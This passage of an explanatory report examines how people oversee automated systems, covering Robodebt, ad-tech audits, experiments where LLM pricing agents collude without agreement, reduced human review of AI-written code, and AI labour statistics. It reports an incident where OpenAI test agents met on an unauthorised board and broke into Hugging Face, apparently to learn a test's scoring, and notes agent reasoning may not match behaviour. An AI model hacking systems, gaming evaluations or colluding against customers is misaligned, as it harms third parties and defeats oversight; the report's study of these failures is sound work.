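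Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, argued in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the real story was how hard the data had been to get and use, though most press coverage was about the missing money. PwC sometimes had to ask four separate parties for permission to see one set of data, and some of the companies in the middle didn't know whose permission they needed. One company recorded a date as 1581900137000, a count of milliseconds, while another wrote 11.01.20, which could mean January or November. The project took nine months longer than planned and cost many times what the advertisers had paid towards it.

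Secrecy explains more in online advertising than in the stock market, because private companies held the records in fragments and access was the main obstacle. But it doesn't explain everything. Even when advertisers and publishers were keen to share their data, getting it took many months. Some of the records needed didn't exist, because the selling side had not stored the same details about each ad as the buying side. Each company knew its own part of the chain, but nobody could follow the money across all of it. An advertiser choosing between two routes through the chain could see what it paid but not what it got for the money, which is a problem for Hayek's view that local knowledge of this kind is enough for a market to work well.

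### Closing the gap

Advertisers had leverage because they could stop buying. Marketing Week reports that some threatened to cut back on programmatic advertising until the supply chain became more accountable. A second study by ISBA and PwC, published in early 2023, found that the unknown delta had fallen from 15 percent to 3 percent. This study took nine months, compared with 15 for the first.

The improvement most likely came from companies agreeing to what ISBA had called for: common definitions, standard contract terms on access to data, and a shared effort to investigate the missing money. These changes didn't require better computers, and advertisers' threats gave the companies a reason to agree.

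The unknown delta can shrink because intermediaries take less in hidden charges or because auditors can match more of the records, and the 3 percent figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Only lower hidden charges save anyone money, though better records show advertisers which fees to dispute.

The improvement also covered only part of the market. In *‘Unknown delta’ discovered as programmatic supply chain transparency improves*, Hickman credits the second study with making the premium end of the business much clearer, but describes "walled gardens", the closed systems of the large platforms, as a remaining barrier. Independent researchers quoted in Digiday's *ISBA's latest programmatic transparency report points to a reduction* also thought there was a long way to go. In the first study, the average advertiser's ads appeared on 40,524 websites, and the twelve publishers accounted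 for only 19 percent of impressions. PwC presumed that the results for the smaller sites would be worse.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used a much simpler system, known as Robodebt. People on benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, because their payments depended on them, while the tax office had a record of their yearly income. Robodebt spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person had reported less, it treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

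Suppose a student has no work for half the year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. Averaged over the year, this comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, that average would entitle her to only A$50 a fortnight while she was out of work. She gets a bill for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

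Anyone who had worked irregular shifts could have explained that averaging yearly income gives the right fortnightly figure only when pay never changes. The method fails for people who move in and out of work, and they are especially likely to need benefits.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

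People discovered the problem without a large investigation. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued with it for almost three more years. In that time, several oversight agencies held inquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia says the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected the use of income averaging. But a ruling about one person's debt cancels only that debt, so the agency could keep sending the same letter to everyone else.

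In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

A full public explanation took another three years. The government set up the inquiry in August 2022, and the Commonwealth gave it more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, but she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

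Holmes's report of July 2023 found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. She called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). She also sharply criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the bodies meant to protect the public from such failures. The list of recommendations published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) has 57 entries. That November, the government accepted what Services Australia, the welfare agency, counts as "all 56", in full or in principle, though accepting a recommendation in principle falls short of carrying it out.

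Robodebt mainly failed the fourth condition, but the agency also lacked the records it needed. The law required fortnightly earnings, and the agency had only a yearly total, so it estimated the fortnightly figures by averaging. Many people inside and outside government understood the scheme, but those with the power to stop it didn't do so.

### Why some repairs came sooner

Lack of understanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to fixing these systems. Robodebt was the easiest of the three to understand, yet it continued for almost three years after the criticism became heavy. The stock exchanges had their new safeguard within six weeks, when nobody could yet say for certain what had gone wrong.

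Part of the reason is that everyone could see the market prices were wrong. People didn't need to understand the crash to know that a share in a healthy company is worth more than a cent. But Australian officials could tell themselves that each debt was probably genuine until somebody proved otherwise, and the proof was usually in a former employer's payroll records.

The people harmed also had very different amounts of power. Exchanges depend on investors, who can take their money elsewhere, and advertisers could withhold their budgets. People on benefits had nothing to withhold, and most couldn't afford to fight a government over a few thousand dollars, so they needed a court case that combined their claims. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions respond to people they need, although three cases that differ in so many other ways can't prove it.

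In each case, investigators could also check the automated system against evidence from outside it. PwC compared fees with written contracts, tribunals could look at payslips, and researchers could see which trader placed each order.

### How far the comparison goes

None of these systems did much that resembles modern AI. Robodebt's calculation was essentially division, and the trading programs followed rules that their owners had written. So did most of the advertising software, though parts of it probably used machine learning to set bids. Once investigators had the right records, they could follow what each part had done, unlike the inspectors in Christiano's 2021 story. The delays in obtaining and matching records are therefore good evidence for the weak form of the claim, but they don't show that people will meet reasoning they can't follow at all.

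The systems were also narrow, and people could turn them off or use something else. An exchange could halt trading, an advertiser could buy space in a newspaper, and the Australian government could stop sending letters. None of these decisions threatened anyone's supply of food or electricity. So the three cases don't show what happens once people depend on the machines as heavily as they do in the scenarios.

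An economy run by AI agents could combine all three problems, with trades as fast as those in the E-Mini market, records as scattered as the advertisers', and results backed by the authority of a welfare agency. This seems plausible, but nobody has observed it. The three cases also make recovery look more common than it is, because we know about them only through investigations that somebody eventually carried out, and an automated system that is still overcharging people unnoticed would not be among them.

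## Experiments and field studies of AI agents at work

Researchers have built very small economies run by AI agents and recorded everything that happened in them. Most are markets in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, sets a company's prices. Nobody has observed a full-scale economy run by AI agents. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from programming, where companies already give AI much of the work and keep detailed records of who checked it.

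### Sellers that never talk to each other

The best-known pricing experiment is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and each uses an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to set its prices. In every round the agent sees both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous round. It then writes new notes and picks a price. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit. Nobody tells it how demand works or that its competitor is also a machine, and it can't contact the competitor.

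If each product costs $10 to make and each firm chooses its best price given the other's price, both charge about $14.70, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $19.20. The agents consistently ended up charging more than the competitive price.

How high the agents set their prices depended on a sentence or two in their instructions. Agents told that pricing below a competitor usually sells more charged about $16.90 on average. Agents told again to do nothing that would undermine profitability charged considerably more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to a monopolist's profits.

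The second version gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version whether undercutting sells more, all said yes. The effect of an instruction was also hard to predict from its meaning. In theory, a seller who cares less about the future should be quicker to undercut, because the retaliation comes later. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better. But the average price hardly moved, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have made the model focus more on it.

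The agents' notes help to explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose a price again. On average, the price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. These effects account for only a small part of the high prices.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, using the version of the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The new agents' prices were closer to the competitive level than the GPT-4 agents' had been, but they still charged $17.90 on average and made profits a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

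### Markets with different agents

Real competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets with four sellers each, using cheap versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Some markets had four copies of one model and others had a mixture. Each arrangement ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

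Collusion is harder with four sellers because undercutting is profitable. Suppose a product costs the sellers $10. If three of them charge the monopoly price and the fourth drops its price to $15, the fourth seller's profit rises by about 70 percent and the others' profits fall by about 60 percent. Four Claude agents still earned 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and four Gemini agents earned 72 percent, while four DeepSeek agents earned 24 percent.

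The GPT agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled. The agents lost too many customers to profit from the high prices, but customers didn't benefit either. An official who checked for collusion by looking for unusually high profits would have found nothing wrong with this market.

In markets where the sellers were different AI models, the seller that pushed prices up usually did not gain the most. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and its prices also settled highest. The others charged a few cents less and took the customers, and DeepSeek earned the most. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a competitor newly undercut it. A regulator who punished the seller that raised prices would therefore punish one that gained less from the increase than two of its competitors.

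Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Lee found no significant difference between mixed and uniform markets overall, although the market with one agent of each kind was less collusive than the average uniform market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about mixing. It found that patient agents keep prices high together and that making the agents differ weakens this collusion, though differences in model size alone had little effect. Which differences a market contains seems to matter a good deal.

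How a company connects a model to its market can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied products so alike that the cheapest seller gets every customer, which should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that received the full history of competitors' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents received only a summary of their own past profits, and every 25 rounds they set the odds of charging each possible price. When these agents competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level.

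This second arrangement is cheaper because the company consults the model less often. An engineer might choose it to save money, and its effect on customers would be a by-product. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions can miss what determines the price.

### A high price with no agreement behind it

Competition law generally requires an agreement between the companies, and the agents in these experiments never make one. An investigator who seized every record would find two sets of instructions to maximise profit and a list of prices. Such a market meets the first two of the four conditions and much of the third, but it is unclear who could act on the records, because they contain no evidence of a conspiracy that a court could punish.

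Outside the laboratory, the investigator also wouldn't know the competitive price. Fish and colleagues could calculate it because they had written the formula for demand. A real shop's high prices might come from expensive premises, loyal customers or a shortage. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations that avoided this problem by comparing margins in the same kind of market before and after stations adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. This software was older than language models, and a pattern across many stations wouldn't prove that any particular station had done something wrong.

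Unlike earlier pricing software, language models give investigators a written account of their reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested how much these accounts help. For nine models, they compared the causes an agent mentioned in its reasoning with the causes that statistical tests found in its pricing. They also compared its stated attitude, competitive or cooperative, with its actual moves.

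The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate but poorly described what its prices responded to. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account when there were three sellers but still charged more than the competitive price, so accurate reasoning did not indicate competitive prices.

Lee and Park claim in their subtitle that reading an agent's reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. This slightly overstates the evidence, since someone searching for cooperative intentions might well have flagged the most collusive model. The evidence better supports their conclusion that such reading is not enough by itself. Even an honest note such as "hold the price and avoid a price war" is something a sensible shopkeeper might think without committing an offence.

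A company that wants to behave well has the same difficulty. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said no. Two merchants could each receive this assurance, use the model in good faith, and still overcharge their customers. American officials have started to object to this kind of ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

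Telling AI agents not to collude may push prices below the ordinary competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that a plain instruction of this kind brought prices down to $1.03 to $1.05 for a product that cost about $1 to make. Few companies would voluntarily accept such low profits. In a different market, where firms chose how much to produce, Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. A regulator would therefore have to test the instruction in the market it was meant for.

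Companies could also worsen collusion between AI agents by trying to raise their profits. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used software to rewrite the agents' instructions automatically. Prices became steadier, and the agents coordinated better even in unfamiliar markets. Customers who use AI to shop may also be at risk. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, again without any agreement.

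These studies all use simple markets with a few sellers and no new entrants, and Fish and colleagues say that theirs leaves out many complexities of real markets. The studies show that high prices can arise without anyone intending them. No one knows how often this happens in practice, though Fish and colleagues report that several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

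### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by the end of the period, 2.09 times as many. The company marked about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

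AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, though even that figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The researchers also looked for signs that people had gamed the target, a risk under Goodhart's law. Developers could have split their work into smaller changes, for example, but the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

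The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The table converts He and colleagues' rounded percentages into numbers of changes, starting from 100, to make it easier to see how much work people were doing.

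| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts this kind of gap between work done and work checked, which appeared here in a company that had deliberately made AI cheap to use.

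### Did the reviews still work?

The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of proposed changes that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These results could mean that review remained effective and that AI reviewers had taken over the routine part of it.

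Some evidence suggests that when people reviewed AI-written code changes, they did so properly. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging.

However, a high merge rate doesn't show that review worked, because reviewers who approved everything would also produce one. Approvals without comment roughly tripled, which suggests that much of the review had become a formality. Some of it may always have been, since people were already approving half of all changes without comment before the target existed. An experienced engineer may also have no comments on a good change.

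Faults may also take too long to appear for the study to have caught them, since most of the AI-written code arrived in its last several months. A weakness that matters only when traffic doubles, or when somebody tries to extend the program two years later, would not yet have led to a reversal. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

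The decline in human attention is well documented, but its consequences aren't. The company could find out more by having engineers carefully inspect a random sample of the changes nobody had read. If they found few faults, the missing reviews would have been mostly unnecessary for catching mistakes. But review also teaches colleagues how the program works, and a low number of reversed changes doesn't show how many people still know.

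In public projects, too, people review AI-written changes less often, though some of the difference comes from who uses AI most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 open-source repositories, mostly from AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for who contributed the changes. Among the heavily automated contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use.

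*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes that a person made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code submitted about two thirds of these changes. They got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core project members, although one would expect reviewers to check outsiders' code more closely.

### More code, but how much more software?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Counting code changes therefore does not show whether people got more out of the software. MIT Sloan describes the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

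At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding but produced 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. Checking could have held releases back, but so could design, coordination or a shortage of ideas worth building. Downloads also depend on how much time users have for new software. Even so, the result shows that anyone who judged progress by coding activity would badly overestimate it.

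People who know a subject well can check more than quantities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on one of the questions.

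Two cases can't establish how often AI research fails, and authors may be hard on work that competes with their own. But these authors had spent a long time on the same question, so their check was unusually good. Most AI-written research won't be read by people who know the question that well. A manager who could see only that the code ran and the experiments had finished would have had much less reason to reject the work.

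AI companies mostly report how much their systems produce. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

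The first figure is believable, since the company that He and colleagues studied reached a similar share, but it doesn't measure how much of the code engineers read. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed a person to intervene. That figure is also self-reported, but it is rather more useful because it gives some idea of how much people are still involved.

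### Working out what 1,200 agents did

The researchers in these studies knew beforehand what they wanted to measure, but investigators of an accident have to work out what happened from whatever the agents left behind. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had likely carried it out. Nobody had a firm suspicion of who was responsible before then, even though OpenAI was running the agents itself.

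OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the AI safety group Redwood also examined the incident and published reports the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

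At one minute per item, one person would need almost 1,200 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read everything. The reports came out 37 days after OpenAI first linked its agents to the attack. Investigators can work that fast only with a large team, a sample of the material, or software that does some of the reading. A team has to agree on what it is looking for, a sample can miss an important message, and somebody has to check the software.

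The reconstruction still took only 44 days from the end of the attack, compared with 147 days for American regulators' final report on the 2010 flash crash. One company had run all the agents, so investigators didn't have to gather records from thousands of traders. But outsiders' access to the agents' records depended on OpenAI.

Counting the agents' messages is easier than establishing why they acted as they did. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about finding out how the test's scoring worked, and less about stealing the answers. This caution is appropriate because an agent's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour. Lee and Park found such a mismatch in a far simpler setting, with two or three sellers and one decision per round. With 1,200 agents, there may also have been no single purpose.

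### Conventions that suit machines

Investigators could at least study what the agents wrote to one another. They may lose that ability if agents develop the shorthand that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues predict. Agents could settle on signals that no person needs to learn, unlike human jargon, which new employees must be able to pick up. If agents also build up shared files and procedures in this shorthand, a human newcomer would face a working environment that nobody designed for people.

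In pricing experiments, AI agents have developed habits that nobody prescribed. The automatically rewritten instructions in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* included rules about keeping a steady discount relative to competitors and avoiding ties. Bichler and colleagues saw some agents set a high price for others to follow, then briefly dip below it to pick up sales. Researchers could decipher these habits because they had all the data and the markets were tiny.

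Who could stop such a drift depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A single company can require its agents to write plain English. Companies that share a marketplace could make this a condition of entry, but nobody could impose it on agents across the open internet.

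*Beyond Human-Readable* (Ustynov, 2026) found that using shorthand to save money can backfire. The experiment used 200 entries from the activity log of a simulated online shop. One version was in ordinary language, with entries such as "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds". Another replaced most of the words with codes. The same Claude model answered the same five questions about each version, starting afresh each time.

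The coded log was 17 percent shorter than the plain-language log, but the model used 67 percent more text overall when working with it, because it had to work out what the codes meant and explain them. It also took seven minutes instead of a minute and a half. All the answers were correct with both logs. Plain language was therefore better for the model as well as for any person who needed to read the log.

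This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one model and one session per format. The model was trained on human writing and had never seen these codes. Agents that had trained on a shorthand, or invented it, would not need to decipher it. The Gradient Institute similarly warns that some supervision methods rely on features of today's models that may not persist.

Even without codes, software could become harder for people to follow. Programmers divide a program into many small files, partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. But opening each file takes an agent time and money. Ustynov estimates that an agent can read an 800-line file in one step, using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for). Reading the same logic spread over 15 files would take 15 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. He therefore suggests using fewer,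 larger files, although he hasn't tested this and notes that models can overlook material in the middle of a long text.

Ustynov warns that changes of this kind can shift work from the agent to the human reviewer, and that a convention is worth adopting only if it reduces their total work. A company might easily misjudge this, because the agent's monthly bill doesn't show the reviewer's extra effort. If reviewers respond by approving more changes without comment, the larger files will seem only to save money.

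One solution he mentions is to store a program in whatever form suits the agents and generate a readable view of it for people. Such tools are still at an early stage. A reviewer who relied on one would be approving the readable view, and would need a way to check that it matched the program.

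## What public statistics show about AI and human wellbeing

Governments can't read every company's records, so they use surveys to learn how AI is changing the economy. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In November 2025 the Bureau changed a few words of this question, and the share of firms answering yes nearly doubled.

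### How many companies use AI

| Date | Use the question asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Early 2024 | producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | any business function | 17.3% |
| July 2026 | any business function | 22% |

The 2023 figure comes from Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, and the latest comes from the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

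The share rises by 18.3 percentage points between the first and last rows. Most of the 7.3-point jump in autumn 2025 came from the change of question, but some firms would have started using AI in those weeks anyway. Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that adoption on the old question was growing by 4.4 points a year. At that rate, it would have grown by about half a point in the six weeks between the last old survey and the first new one. That leaves 6.8 points, or 37 percent of the whole rise, due to the new wording.

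AI use grew by a factor of 2.7 in two years on the old question and 1.27 in eight months on the new one, or about 3.4 overall. Reading the table as a single series would instead suggest sixfold growth. The Bureau could have measured the effect of the wording directly by asking each version to a random half of the firms for a few months.

The new question is still the better one. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not think it produces "goods", and that the old wording missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp sells services to businesses and publishes its own adoption index, so it has an interest in the subject, but the criticism seems fair. The old wording also made American firms' use of AI look surprisingly low. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* uses the relationship between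 the two kinds of question in Europe to estimate that American firms use AI about as much as Dutch firms, which are among Europe's heaviest users.

The measured rate of AI use depends on whether one counts firms or workers. Around the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. The two shares differ because large firms use AI more and most firms are small.

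The survey also predicts adoption over the next few months fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, which matched actual use at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The next forecast was slightly too high. More than 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts actual use at 17 to 20 percent up to May.

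The main weakness for oversight is that firms can only answer yes or no when asked whether they use AI. A baker who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a bank that lets AI agents refuse loans. The government learns how many firms use AI, but not which decisions they have handed over to it or whether anyone checks the results.

### Are young people losing jobs to AI?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known American study of AI and young workers. Catalini and colleagues cited an early version. The August 2026 version uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

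Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people have lost ground mostly because firms are hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

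Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown AI to be the cause, and they report several results that count against it. The most exposed occupations have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed since the peak in 2020, but 13 of those points only reversed an unusual boom during the pandemic. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated decline in the most exposed group from 18 to 9 percent. But AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so it may affect graduates more, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's effect from the estimate.

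The decline is also much smaller in public data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in ADP's payroll records but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. The 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both, but differ for education, health and public administration. ADP's figures are therefore a better guide to office-based industries than to the whole economy.

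Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in the junior share of hires better than AI does. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, so a firm whose staff work from home gains less from hiring them. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Lambert and Schindler compare occupations that are as far apart in exposure as carpentry and financial analysis are on remote work. Taken separately, greater exposure to AI and greater exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When both are included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work hardly changes, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

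The same occupations rank high on both AI exposure and suitability for remote work. Software developers can work from home and use AI for much of their work, while electricians can do neither. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by looking at occupations that are high on one measure and low on the other. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but mostly have to work in person, and many therapists can work remotely but are less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, which remote work doesn't easily explain. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation on the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline.

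The economist David Deming favours remote work as the explanation because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, as he told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). That is a good reason to think AI didn't start the decline, but it does little to explain why the gap kept widening until 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, when many firms had barely begun to use AI.

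### Why unemployment might not show it

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. One might expect a spike if AI were shutting young people out of work. The paper used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in those months with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. A broader rate, which included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed, was nearly two points higher but also showed no significant increase.

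This is compatible with the payroll study. Suppose there are 100 young people, of whom 50 work in exposed occupations, 45 work in other occupations, and 5 are unemployed. If five would-be analysts take jobs in shops instead, employment in exposed occupations falls from 50 to 45, or 10 percent, and employment elsewhere rises from 45 to 50, or 11 percent. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure the gap is 19 percent (1 − 0.90 ÷ 1.11), but unemployment hasn't changed. The headline figure may therefore be less serious than it sounds, since five people in a hundred taking different jobs can produce it. The change may still matter a great deal to those five people, and to firms that will need experienced analysts in ten years.

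The household survey could also miss a modest effect because it includes few recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu call their study a useful first test and don't rule out larger effects later, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

Evidence from firms that bought an AI tool is more direct. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examines companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and uses the way they buy software to separate the tool's effect from that of their other plans. Adoption reduced technical hiring, mainly of juniors in jobs that are mostly coding, and didn't lead more people to leave. Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to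 use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work required judgement than when it was routine. This is weaker evidence than the Copilot study because the managers were answering about an imaginary vacancy.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of junior programmers, but how much it contributed to the wider decline is unknown. Finding out would require records of which firms use AI, for which tasks, and whom they hire. Lambert and Schindler could tell from job advertisements which firms offered remote work, but they had no comparable measure of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't look up which firms in their data use AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities.

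### Who answers, and who owns the data

Public surveys are also getting less reliable. About 90 percent of households answered the monthly employment survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than 70 percent did in 2025. Suppose 5 percent of the people who answer are unemployed, compared with 8 percent of those who don't. The survey would then understate unemployment by 0.3 points if 90 percent of people answered, and by almost one point if 68 percent did. Statisticians can correct for known differences between the two groups, such as age, but not for unknown ones. An error of almost one point could hide the kind of change Fairlie and Wu were looking for.

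Language models are a newer problem for surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent answering online questionnaires had passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. The risk is greatest in commercial panels that anyone can join to earn small payments. Official surveys are safer because agencies choose whom to contact, but a manager could still have an AI assistant fill in the Census Bureau's form.

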